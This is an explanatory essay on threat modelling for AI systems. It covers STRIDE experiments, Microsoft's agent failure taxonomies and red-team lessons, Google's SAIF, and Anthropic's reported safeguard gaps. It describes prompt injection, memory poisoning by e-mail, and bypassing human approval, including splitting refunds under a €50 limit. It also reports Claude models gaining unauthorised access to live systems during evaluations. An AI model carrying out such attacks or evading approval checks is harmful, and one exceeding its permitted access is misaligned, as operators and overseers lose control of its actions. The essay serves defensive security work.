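A developer can remove an agent's unnecessary permission only after somebody notices it. Teams look for such weaknesses through threat modelling, a structured review of a design. Many use a threat taxonomy in these reviews, so experiments on threat modelling can show whether a list of threats helps people find more threats.

### Four questions and a diagram

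Under the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short statement of principles quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, a team asks what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did a good enough job. *ThreatForest* (2026), a paper on a tool that automates part of this work, roughly estimates that a threat modelling session takes 90 to 120 minutes and needs people from several teams.

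To answer the first question, teams usually draw a *data-flow diagram*, which shows external entities (people or systems outside the design), processes (running software) and data stores, with arrows for the data flowing between them. A *trust boundary* is a line on the diagram between parts with different levels of privilege, and data that crosses it needs checking.

Suppose an online furniture shop is about to launch a customer-support chatbot. The chatbot is a language model fine-tuned on 60,000 old support tickets, and it can issue refunds. A developer, a security engineer and a risk analyst meet for two hours. The developer draws a data-flow diagram in which the customer is an external entity; the chat service, model, fine-tuning job and refund service are processes; and the order database and old tickets are data stores. The team then goes through the arrows, which show how data moves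 between these parts.

| Data flow | Does it cross a trust boundary? |
|---|---|
| Customer's message to the chat service | Yes, because anyone can type anything |
| Order record to the chat service | Partly, because customers type the delivery notes |
| Message, order record and the shop's instructions to the model | Yes, and trusted and untrusted text arrive together |
| Refund request from the model to the refund service | Yes, because a customer may have steered the model |
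| Old tickets to the fine-tuning job | Yes, because customers wrote half of every ticket |

The developer first drew the tickets inside the boundary because they were in the company's own database. The security engineer then asked who had written them. Practitioners in the 2023 survey may have made the same mistake when they said that outsiders could not reach their training data.

Van den Berghe and Joosen argue that the five kinds of element in these diagrams are too few to represent data and security concepts properly. In the shop's diagram, for example, a single arrow into the model stands for both the shop's instructions and a stranger's text.

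An experiment with 98 students also gives some reason not to spend the whole meeting drawing the diagram. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked the students to judge which threats on a list were real and which were made up. Students who already had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between parts of a system, did not do significantly better when they also had a data-flow diagram. However, they were checking threats that someone else had written down, and a diagram may help more with finding threats.

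### STRIDE and its poor fit with AI

STRIDE is widely used to help answer the second question, what can go wrong. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created it in 1999, and Microsoft popularised it. Its name comes from the initials of six threat categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example at the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Passing as another user or program | A stranger asks about someone else's order |
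| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | Someone alters the amount of a refund on its way to the refund service |
| Repudiation | Being able to deny an action | A customer denies asking for a refund, and the shop kept no log |
| Information disclosure | Obtaining private information | The chatbot repeats an address from an old ticket |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable to its users | Thousands of very long messages keep the chatbot busy |
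| Elevation of privilege | Gaining access that one should not have | A customer gets into the support manager's account |

In the standard procedure, the type of element determines which categories to consider. An analyst checks external entities for spoofing and repudiation, and checks data stores and data flows for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. The analyst checks processes for all six categories.

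Some attacks on AI fit this scheme well. Poisoning the tickets is tampering, and extracting personal data from the model is information disclosure. Prompt injection is harder to classify. If a customer types that a supervisor has already approved a full refund, the message arrives unaltered through a channel meant to accept messages. One analyst might call this elevation of privilege, because the customer gains control of the chatbot's power to pay refunds. Another might call it spoofing, because the customer passes off their own text as a supervisor's.

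Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* attributes such difficulties to the mixing of instructions and data, unpredictable outputs, and tools and memory that let one failure spread to other parts of a system.

STRIDE also directs attention to intruders. The shop deliberately gave the chatbot access to refunds, so an analyst looking for stolen privileges could easily overlook this access. No category covers harm without an attacker, such as when a customer relies on a returns policy that the chatbot invented. Microsoft advises teams to consider such accidents together with attacks.

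*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language-model systems, reinterprets each STRIDE category for language models and adds the matching OWASP label where there is one. This lets security engineers keep a scheme they know, but an engineer who learned the original definitions and a developer who learned the new ones may mean different things by the same category.

### The session at the furniture shop

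Before looking for attacks, the team agrees on what the chatbot must never do, as Microsoft recommends. The risk analyst proposes that it never refund more than the customer paid or reveal one customer's data to another. They then go through the data flows one at a time, using STRIDE and the OWASP list for language-model applications. The team spends most of the discussion on four of the threats.

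| Threat | How the team found it | Decision | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer talks the model into an unjustified refund | "Excessive agency" on the OWASP list | The refund service checks the order and the amount itself, and a person approves anything over €50 | Developer |
| The chatbot repeats personal details from old tickets | "Information disclosure" in STRIDE | Remove personal details and fine-tune the model again before launch | Risk analyst, who can delay the launch |
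| The model has learned from past frauds which stories earn a refund | "Tampering" in STRIDE, applied to the tickets | Remove tickets later identified as fraud, do not retrain automatically on new chats, and accept the remaining risk | Security engineer |
| A customer recovers the money through the card company and then claims it again from the chatbot | The risk analyst remembered a case from before the chatbot | The refund service checks for card disputes before paying | Developer |

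The lists helped the team decide where to look, but people had to supply the facts. The general phrase "excessive agency" was useful because it led the developer to check the refund service, which turned out to pay any amount the model requested. The STRIDE label for the third threat was slightly misleading, because the fraudsters wanted money and didn't know they were training a model. A search for deliberately planted tickets would have missed theirs.

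Neither list led to the fourth threat. The team could classify it as repudiation, because the customer conceals a payment, but only after somebody had thought of it. The risk analyst had no special knowledge of AI but had seen how people cheat the shop.

Ranking risks by impact multiplied by likelihood gives misleading results only if the analyst uses the likelihood per conversation. Microsoft warns against this method because something that happens once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day in a global product. It recommends setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. But an estimate of the number of bad refunds per year already allows for scale, and a small shop needs such an estimate to decide whether a €50 limit is worth the staff time.

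To answer the last of the four questions, the security engineer spends a day trying to get undeserved refunds from a test version of the chatbot. The team also agrees to meet again whenever the chatbot gets a new tool or new training data.

### How many threats do people find?

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, measured how well 57 master's students used STRIDE over three years of a university course. The main results come from 41 of them, working in ten teams on a newspaper publisher's online system. Two experts marked each team's reported threats as correct or incorrect and counted the threats it had missed. They used two standard measures:

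precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Here TP is the number of correct threats a team reported, FP the number of incorrect ones and FN the number it missed. The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Precision averaged 81% and recall 36%. One team missed only two threats, which raised the average recall considerably. The median team found about 26% of the threats.

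Each person found an average of 1.8 correct threats an hour, or one every 33 minutes, and writing the threats up halved that rate. Teams that spent longer did not find more. Most students thought the method easy or of normal difficulty and did not realise how much they had missed. In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls, and their recall was slightly lower, at 31%.

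These students had a list of concrete threats under each STRIDE category, taken from a book of threat trees. The experts counted a threat as missed if it was on the trees and applied to the system but the team had not mentioned it. So the teams overlooked most of the relevant entries in their own reference material. Scandariato and colleagues suspect that the number of entries overwhelmed the students, as the trees had 16 for information disclosure and 20 for denial of service.

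The study can't show whether lists make people overlook new threats, because its scoring rule counted a threat as correct only if the experts could relate it to an entry on the trees. A team that thought of a real threat missing from the book, like the shop's double refund, would have gained nothing and might have lost marks.

The study does give a hint that the procedure improves designs. The four teams in the third year wrote security requirements for login and access rights both before and after the STRIDE analysis. In the first round, all four assumed that some form of login existed. In the second, they required strong passwords, protected connections and sessions that expire. But they had also had more time to think about the system by then, and no other group repeated the exercise without STRIDE.

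Two later experiments compared variants of STRIDE. In the *per-element* variant, analysts examine each part of the diagram alone, and in the *per-interaction* variant they examine pairs of parts that exchange data. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018) tested both on 110 students, and *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the test with 45. Scandariato and colleagues counted each person's hours, while the later experiments counted the team's hours, so the table divides the later rates by the approximate team size.

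| Study | Variant | Correct threats per person-hour | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues | Per element | 1.8 | 81% | 36% |
| *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* | Per element | about 1.1 | about 60% | 62% |
| *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* | Per interaction | about 0.8 | about 60% | 49% |
| Mbaka and Tuma | Per element | about 1.3 | 40% | not measured |
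| Mbaka and Tuma | Per interaction | about 1.8 | 43% | not measured |

Only the difference in recall was statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma conclude that the two variants are not equivalent in precision or speed, but their test only failed to show that they are equivalent. A team can probably choose whichever variant it prefers.

The students in the replication found more real threats than the low precision suggests, because Mbaka and Tuma marked a threat as incorrect if it had the wrong STRIDE category or no description. One pair listed 70 threats and had 63 marked wrong, largely because of missing explanations. The furniture shop would still want to know about a real threat listed under the wrong category.

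Professionals seem to make fewer outright errors, though the evidence comes from very few teams. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared STRIDE with a variant that begins with the system's most valuable assets, using 15 participants at two automotive organisations. Teams found the same number of threats with either method in the available time, but those that began with assets found twice as many high-priority ones.

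*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an earlier paper on one of these organisations, reports that neither team there recorded a wrong threat. But 15 of the STRIDE team's 27 threats were too vague to judge, while all 13 from the other team were usable. With only one team per method at each organisation, the difference could easily come from the people rather than the method. Still, agreeing first on what matters takes little effort, and developers can't act on a long list of vague threats.

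### With and without a catalogue

Supporters of lists argue that people can't look for an attack they have never heard of, and that common names let one team use another's results. Critics worry that people will work through the entries mechanically, stop at the last one and miss attacks the list's compilers did not foresee.

The most direct test is in *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2023). Fifteen air traffic management professionals were asked to find threats to a remotely operated airport control tower, and countermeasures. Of the nine with security knowledge, four worked with a catalogue and five without. Independent experts scored the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

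| Security experts | Threats | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| With a catalogue (4 people) | 4.12 | 3.75 |
| Without a catalogue (5 people) | 2.80 | 2.80 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.02 and 0.03). An exact test on groups of four and five can't give a p-value below 2/126, or about 0.016, so the result for threats is almost as strong as an experiment this small could produce. The scores depended mainly on how specific and important the threats were for the control tower. Nobody counted how many threats each person missed or how many they found outside the catalogue. The experiment therefore supports the claim that lists improve experts' work, but it doesn't test either of the critics' main worries.

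The results for beginners are less encouraging. Eighteen students worked in pairs with either a catalogue of 32 threats written for air traffic or a general one with 621 threats and about 2,500 pages. The scores for threats were 3.33 and 3.08 respectively, which was not a significant difference, although the students considered the short catalogue more useful. No students worked without a catalogue, so the experiment can't show whether either one helped them.

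The evidence doesn't settle whether a good list of threats can replace a scarce security engineer, as managers may hope. De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, in *The role of catalogues of threats and security controls*, reported that people without security expertise who used catalogues matched security experts who had none. In a similar comparison in the 2023 paper, six non-experts with a catalogue scored 2.50 for threats and the five experts without one scored 2.80. The paper calls this result inconclusive, which is the safer reading because finding no difference among 11 people is poor evidence that none exists.

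Evidence on shared names for threats is mostly opinion. Labunets and colleagues interviewed 20 air traffic specialists, who considered well-defined terms the most important aid to sharing results. This supports using an agreed vocabulary, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the names from that of the catalogue's other content.

Some of the professionals had also seen checklist thinking. One who had no catalogue watched colleagues get lost in the long one and keep returning to "the same two or three items". Senior experts recommended brainstorming first, then using the catalogue to check for gaps. This advice is sensible because it leaves room for threats like the double refund, but Labunets and colleagues did not compare it with starting from the catalogue.

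### Tests on AI systems

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied three threat-modelling methods designed for AI to a small company's real system, which uses language models to read customers' e-mails and PDF attachments and to write market reports. The researchers then checked which of the ten categories on OWASP's 2025 list each method had covered. One category did not apply, leaving nine.

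The method based on STRIDE covered three of the nine: information disclosure, poisoning and unbounded consumption. It missed prompt injection, even though the system reads e-mail from outside. The other two methods covered those three and prompt injection. No method covered excessive agency, supply-chain weaknesses, improper output handling, misinformation or leaks of the system prompt.

All three methods came with their own lists of attacks, so a list made for AI did not guarantee wide coverage. The furniture shop would have had the same problem with these methods, because the "excessive agency" category led the developer to the refund service. But Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues had no independent record of what was wrong with the company's system. Some of the missing categories may have contained no serious threat, and a threat outside OWASP's list would not have counted.

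Seven of the company's developers read a report on the results and rated ThreatFinderAI highest of the methods. It was the only one with supporting software, and it draws on ATLAS among other sources. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have noticed the risk of leaks through cloud services. This is good evidence that lists can teach developers about unfamiliar attacks. But the developers had not used the methods themselves, and they asked for templates, short training and a link to their ticketing system before they would adopt one.

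Language models can do some of this work, but the available tests cover only parts of it. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), the best of five models was 72% accurate at sorting threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE categories. Those models are now well out of date, but sensitivity to the prompt may be a more lasting problem. According to *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), small changes in wording, spacing or line breaks could change the classification, so two colleagues might get different labels for the same threat.

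Sorting threats is also easier than finding them. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes how to compare the output of STRIDE-GPT, an automated threat-modelling tool, with a catalogue of threats to a payment protocol for AI agents. It acknowledges that using the same definitions for both may make them agree more. Shared definitions could also lead both to miss the same threats. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a better test, in which people check threats with or without a model's help, and reports a pilot with 41 students.

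The experiments moderately support using a list, but offer very little support for relying on one. Experts with a catalogue did better work, but the students observed by Scandariato and colleagues missed most of the relevant entries in theirs, and none of the studies measured whether a list makes people overlook threats that are not on it. Most participants were students, and *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) notes that few studies examine threat modelling in practice. For now, the furniture shop should probably brainstorm first, then use a short list to look for gaps, and record where each threat came from. After a few sessions, it could use those records to see which threats its own lists tend to miss.

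## What companies report about their own programmes

The furniture shop found the main weaknesses in its chatbot in one meeting of three people. A company with thousands of engineers also has to decide which projects need such a meeting, who must attend, and how teams will share what they find. Microsoft has published detailed accounts of how it does this, and Google and Anthropic have published enough for useful comparisons.

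### Microsoft's lifecycle and its extension to AI

Since 2004, Microsoft's product teams have had to follow the company's Secure Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security requirements that apply from design to operation. Microsoft combines automated checks with human reviews, and advises others to reserve human reviews for their most critical systems.

In February 2026, Microsoft announced an extension called SDL for AI. Microsoft argues that conventional software has clear trust boundaries, while AI systems blur them by combining data, tools and agents on one platform. The extension's six "pillars" are mostly about how people work.

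| Pillar | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Research | Studying new attacks, such as prompt injection and poisoning |
| Policy | Rules for development and deployment, which change as research and incidents reveal more |
| Standards | Technical requirements and reusable designs that put the policy into practice |
| Enablement | Tools and training for engineers, product managers and researchers |
| Cross-functional collaboration | Bringing several disciplines together to anticipate risks |
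| Continuous improvement | Using experience to revise the standards, policies and training |

It also covers six technical areas: threat modelling, observability (how easily staff can see what a system is doing), memory protection, agents' identities and access rights, model release, and ways to shut a system down. For the e-mail assistant, access rights would determine whether it could forward mail, and staff would need observability to tell if it had done so.

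Training product managers is a good idea because they help decide what developers work on. Several developers in Mink's interviews thought the people who set their requirements knew too little about attacks to ask for protection. Microsoft says that AI risks often begin in business processes and user interfaces, traditionally the concern of business-risk experts and usability teams, but it does not list risk analysts among the people it trains.

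Microsoft wants security staff and engineers to write requirements and model threats together, and to test defences on real workloads. It also wants each policy to show what good work looks like and explain how a measure reduces risk, so that engineers see security as part of their craft. The approach is sensible, but the announcement gives no course content, training hours or results. Microsoft promised practical guidance on the six technical areas over the following months.

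### The taxonomy of 2019

Microsoft had adapted its lifecycle to machine learning more than six years earlier. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 intentional failures, which an attacker causes, and 6 unintentional ones, such as a system that nobody tested under realistic conditions. Some names differ from NIST's. For example, the paper uses "perturbation attack" for evasion and "model stealing" for model extraction.

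They tried an early version with security and machine-learning teams at Microsoft, 23 external partners, standards organisations and governments. Software developers and lawyers often interpreted a machine-learning failure as a familiar software attack, such as data theft. They give no figures, but few other reports describe how people in different jobs understood the same taxonomy. David C later made a similar observation, that security professionals confuse prompt injection with SQL injection.

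Siva Kumar and colleagues responded by stating, for each attack, whether the attacker breaks the usual rules on access. In 7 of the 11 attacks, the attacker breaks none of these rules. Someone extracting a model sends queries just as a paying customer would, so a security analyst who looks only for break-ins will find nothing wrong.

The taxonomy led to two changes in Microsoft's process. Engineers building machine-learning systems got a threat-modelling guide to use before deployment. Incident responders got a "bug bar", a table that rates the severity of machine-learning vulnerabilities alongside ordinary ones. If a researcher reported that a model leaked training data, the responder would no longer have to invent a category or guess its urgency. This is good evidence that a company can build a shared vocabulary into routine work, but it doesn't show that engineers then found more flaws.

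### From predicted failures to observed ones

In April 2025, Microsoft published a separate taxonomy for AI agents, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. Bryan, Severi and colleagues developed it using failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how a system could fail and what would follow from each failure. They interviewed outside developers of agents, worked with Microsoft's research, security and responsible-AI teams, and tested existing systems. The taxonomy contains 27 failure modes in four groups.

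| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| New with agents | 6, including agent impersonation | 4, including loss of an organisation's knowledge |
| Known from other AI systems | 10, including memory poisoning | 7, including hallucinations |

A case study shows how the parts of an agent can combine to cause a failure. An attacker sends an e-mail that corrupts an e-mail assistant's memory, then uses the corrupted memory to steal data. Microsoft recommends requiring outside validation before an agent stores anything in its memory, and restricting which components can use that memory. It suggests that engineers use the taxonomy during design, security staff use it to plan tests, and risk professionals use it as an overview.

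Microsoft's red team calls indirect prompt injection "XPIA" but has not spelled out the abbreviation consistently. Bryan and colleagues expand it as "cross domain prompt injection", whereas three months earlier another paper from the same team had expanded it as "cross-prompt injection attack". Both phrases mean the same thing, but a new employee who searched for one could miss documents that use the other.

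In June 2026, Microsoft added seven categories. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons for the revision:

- Open-source agents spread faster than security teams could prepare for them. A security audit of OpenClaw shortly after its launch found 512 vulnerabilities, and its registry of add-ons contained 336 malicious ones.
- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became the usual way to connect models to tools, and 99 vulnerabilities in related software received official identifiers in 2025.
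- Companies began using agents that operate a computer through its screen, which the first version had not covered separately.
- Microsoft's red team had spent twelve months testing deployed agents.

The table describes the new categories and gives the closest entry on OWASP's lists, though some of the matches are loose.

| New category | Meaning | Closest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A component from outside contains instructions that change how an agent behaves | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
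| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal | Agent goal hijack |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent claims a false identity or permissions, and another agent accepts the claim unchecked | Identity and privilege abuse |
| Computer use agent visual attack | Something on the screen looks harmless to people but contains instructions for the agent | Agent goal hijack |
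| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases the agent's later decisions | Memory and context poisoning |
| MCP or plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust that an agent places in its tools and their descriptions | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | An agent reveals how it works, which helps an attacker plan the next step | Hidden context exposure |

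Bryan, who led Microsoft's taxonomy, also served on the expert review board for OWASP's agentic list, so the overlap, like that between ATLAS and OWASP, is not independent confirmation. He describes his work on the board in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, which also promotes the company's software for building agents.

Microsoft also changed how it described the first taxonomy. In April 2025 it said it had taken steps to ground the taxonomy in "concrete and realistic failures and risk", beginning with its own red-team findings. In June 2026 it called the same version "largely forward-looking". Both descriptions could be fair, because the first version combined some test results with predictions, but the earlier description would probably have given a manager more confidence in the taxonomy.

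Microsoft says the year of testing confirmed some predictions and disproved others. It does not say in the announcement which predictions failed, information that would help trainers decide which topics to drop.

The red team succeeded most consistently at getting past human approval, which Microsoft calls "human-in-the-loop bypass". People approved requests because they had seen too many of them, or because each step looked harmless and only the combination was dangerous. Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning were also frequent, and often occurred together. All three were on the 2025 list as failures already known from other AI systems. The main findings in the announcement include none of the six security failures that Microsoft had considered new with agents. Some of those six involve several agents working together, and the red team may have tested fewer such systems. Even so,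 a short course for developers of agents should probably start with the familiar failures.

Microsoft describes these frequencies only as "high" or "very high". It does not say how many systems it tested, how often each attack failed, or whether the red team tried every attack on every system. A method that testers favour will produce more findings than one they rarely try.

The finding on human approval is still a useful warning for the furniture shop, which requires a person to approve any refund over €50. A customer might obtain five €40 refunds on one order without anyone seeing them. The refund service should therefore add up the refunds for each order before applying the limit. For larger actions, Microsoft advises generating the approval request from what the agent is about to do rather than from the agent's own description, and requiring stronger approval for actions that are hard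 to undo.

### Lessons from 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 generative AI products. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, drew eight lessons from this work:

1. Understand what the system can do and where people will use it.
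2. Attackers don't need advanced mathematics to break an AI system.
3. Red teaming is different from running a safety benchmark.
4. Automation helps testers cover more risks.
5. Human judgement remains essential.
6. Harms such as bias and offensive content are common but hard to measure.
7. Language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones.
8. The work of securing AI systems never ends.

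The first lesson is for the red team to start with the harm a product could do and work back to the ways an attacker could cause it. Many people would use a taxonomy in the opposite order, starting with the list of attacks. The same language model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patients' records, and the second use deserves much more testing.

The second lesson supports the criticism that academic courses on evasion focus too much on calculations. Bullwinkel and colleagues often found that simple methods worked as well as mathematical ones, which usually need full access to the model. They also attacked whole products, because testing the model alone would miss weaknesses in the software around it.

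A safety benchmark runs the same test questions on many models, so it can measure only harms already defined, while a red team can look for new ones. For example, Microsoft's red team connected a language model to speech software to see whether the system could run a persuasive telephone scam. In another operation, the team tested how a chatbot responded to people in distress, and Microsoft is working with psychologists and other experts on guidelines for such tests.

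For each operation, the team records the system, the person the team is imitating, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. It uses labels from ATLAS and ATT&CK where it can. In two of the five published cases, the team imitated ordinary or distressed users rather than attackers.

Even this experienced team does not label its cases consistently. In one case, testers placed instructions in an image to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. In another, they used a written prompt to do the same. Bullwinkel and colleagues call both "jailbreaking" in the text, but give the first the ATLAS label for prompt injection and the second the label for jailbreak. An analyst who searched for the jailbreak label would find only the second case. Each label is defensible, so a company that wants comparable records probably needs a rule for such cases as well as a taxonomy.

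Some of the lessons are out of date. In January 2025, automation mostly meant PyRIT, Microsoft's free tool for generating prompts, running attacks and scoring the answers. By August 2026, Fabian, who heads Google's red teams, was advising red teams to build agents that can eventually carry out whole attacks (*The Evolving Role of the Red Team in the Era of Agentic Security*, 2026). He recommends automating one step at a time and warns that attackers' agents may finish before an analyst has read the alert. If so, training analysts to recognise attacks will help less unless some of the company's defences can act without an analyst.

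Bullwinkel and colleagues also predicted that prompt injection would eventually become like the buffer overflow, a once widespread software flaw that secure design and layers of defence have largely contained. But in June 2026, indirect prompt injection was still the Microsoft red team's most reliable way into a system. Their practical advice, which has lasted better, is that developers should assume a model given untrusted text could produce any output, and a model given private information could reveal it.

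### How findings get back to developers

Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to fix them. This division makes it clear who is responsible for what, which many of the companies in the interviews had failed to do. It also means that a risk the red team finds remains until a product team acts on it.

In one of the published cases, the red team found that an AI service for processing video used an outdated component, which could let a malicious file reach the company's internal resources. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network. The flaw was conventional, so knowledge of AI attacks would not have helped much.

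Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through what it calls break-fix cycles, in which the red team attacked the models, developers improved them, and the red team attacked again. The attacks have to be repeated because a fix may introduce new problems. Across the company, SDL for AI is supposed to feed such experience into standards, policies and training, but Microsoft gives no example of a finding that changed a training course.

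In *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, Grzelak, Olive and Pande explain that a red-team finding at Google can become an automatic test for the same weakness, an alert that helps security staff detect the attack, or a consideration in the design of later products. Google's threat intelligence staff also tell the red team which methods real attackers use.

Because a language model's answers vary, an automatic test has to run many times. Suppose an attack on the furniture shop's chatbot succeeds with probability p each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n tests in a row will miss it is:

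P(miss) = (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

An attack that works 2% of the time has about an 82% chance of going unnoticed in ten tests. The shop would need about 149 tests to reduce that chance to 5%. Grzelak and colleagues recommend putting ordinary, predictable software around the model where possible, because developers can test it separately. For example, a developer can reliably check that the shop's refund service rejects a refund larger than the payment, whatever the chatbot requests.

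Google also uses its exercises to teach the staff who defend its systems. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, report that the red team keeps a detailed log of each exercise. The team then compares the log with what the defenders detected and missed, and shares the results with the relevant teams as "attack narratives". The defenders therefore learn about attacks on systems they know, soon after they had a chance to detect them. This resembles the phishing pages that employees saw after clicking. Google does not report whether the defenders catch more attacks in later exercises, though this should be fairly easy to measure from its logs.

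Fabian and Rosenblatt say real attacks on AI have so far been rare, which is one reason they consider red teaming important. They are probably right that a company with few real incidents has to learn from simulated ones. But with few real attacks for comparison, it is hard to check whether the simulations resemble what attackers will do.

### Google's Secure AI Framework

Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023. Google advises organisations to first understand how they will use AI, then assemble a team, and then give everyone on it a basic introduction to AI. The fourth step is to apply the framework's six elements, which include extending attack detection to AI systems and considering AI risks as part of the surrounding business process. Giving the introduction before applying these elements makes sense for a team whose members know different parts of the subject.

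*Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) matches the framework's 15 risks to specific controls, including employee education. All Google staff receive security and privacy training when they join, with regular updates, as well as training in AI literacy. Engineers also receive technical training in secure coding, threat modelling and designs that protect privacy. The paper does not report how many people finished these courses or what they learned.

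The paper is also a guide to Google's products. For each control, it describes what Google does and then what a customer should consider, often a paid service. Under red teaming, for example, it describes Google's internal team and recommends an assessment by Mandiant, which Google owns. For staff training, it mostly points to free courses and general advice. A manager could use the list of risks without buying anything, but the list of products is not evidence of what works best.

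### Gaps at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published accounts of failures in its safeguards. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cybersecurity evaluations. A third party's misconfigured test environment was connected to the internet. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that researchers could test them.

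Most of the changes described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* are technical controls. The company paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks and added software to monitor what models do in them. It is also building controls that would stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection, even if they forgot their training.

Another gap lasted much longer. Anthropic began deploying models with filters to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and corrected the models' answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites Anthropic's risk report, about 50,000 people had access to the unfiltered models and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors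 had vetted these people, and many of the vendors' screening processes were inadequate.

The figure of 133 million exchanges measures unfiltered use and doesn't show how much misuse occurred. The case shows why a security review should cover every phase of the lifecycle. Anthropic's safeguards protected its models in deployment but did not cover a part of development where tens of thousands of outsiders used them. A team can avoid this gap by listing everyone who can send a prompt to a model, including contractors and testers, and checking which safeguards apply to each group.

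### What the numbers measure

Microsoft publishes most of its training figures in reports on the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme it launched after a 2023 breach of Exchange Online, its e-mail service. The breach happened almost two decades after Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) compulsory, which shows that a compulsory process can leave serious gaps. The SDL may still have been useful, since nobody knows how many other breaches it prevented.

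Microsoft's April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, says the company tested a toolkit for secure design with 20 product teams and then gave it to 22,000 employees. Petri's *Microsoft Reinforces Cybersecurity Commitment in Latest Secure Future Initiative Report* says the toolkit contains best practices, conversation cards and workshop tools. THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) adds attendance figures for the company's Security Academy. The later figures in the table come from Microsoft's November 2025 and July 2026 progress reports, which are also titled *Securing our future*.

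| Figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50,000 employees took part in the Security Academy | April 2025 | Attendance |
| 22,000 employees received the secure-design toolkit | April 2025 | Distribution |
| 95% of employees completed training on AI-powered cyberattacks | November 2025 | Completion |
| Engineers' sentiment about security rose nine points from early 2024 | November 2025 | Attitude |
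| More than 99% of full-time employees completed Trust Code training | July 2026 | Completion |
| Security engineers confirmed more than 90% of an AI system's findings about cloud services | July 2026 | Precision |

None of these figures measures whether employees can recognise an attack on an AI system. The November course covered attacks that use AI, such as convincing phishing e-mails written by a language model. An employee could do well on it without having heard of poisoning or prompt injection. Trust Code training is a general compliance course.

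High completion rates show that a very large company can get nearly everyone through a compulsory course, which is an achievement, since most people in the San Diego phishing trial never finished the voluntary training. But in that trial, having recently taken a compulsory course made little difference to how often people clicked on phishing links, so a completion rate is weaker evidence that training works than even a change in attitude.

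The nine-point rise in engineers' sentiment is the only before-and-after comparison in the table. Over the same period, Microsoft also tied security to performance reviews and reorganised its security leadership. Any of these changes could have affected the engineers' answers, and engineers may answer more favourably when they know their employer rewards concern for security.

The 90% figure measures precision, so it indicates that the AI system raises few false alarms. It does not measure recall, so the system could still miss most of the real weaknesses, as the student threat-modelling teams did.

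While only 20 teams had Microsoft's toolkit, reviewers could have measured its effect better by comparing the number of flaws in those teams' new designs with the number in new designs from similar teams without it.

### How far to trust the accounts

Companies decide what to publish, and they have good reasons to leave out failed courses, ignored findings and successful attacks. They may also leave out details that would help attackers or identify customers. Outside readers usually cannot tell whether a company omitted something for those reasons or to hide a failure.

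Selective reporting is a particular problem with red teaming, because companies can use the term for anything from an afternoon of trying prompts to months of organised attacks. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed industry cases and research papers and concluded that red teaming could be valuable but that presenting it as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater". Microsoft's account of its 100 products is less open to this criticism, because Microsoft describes the red team's methods and says that the work will never be complete. But the account contains only five case studies from more than 80 operations, which the team chose to illustrate its lessons.

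A company's unflattering admissions deserve more weight than the successes it reports. Anthropic had little commercial reason to reveal that its filters were off for eleven months. Microsoft likewise had little commercial reason to reveal that its own red team often got past the human approval step in agents it sells. These accounts may be incomplete, but the companies are unlikely to have exaggerated them to attract customers.

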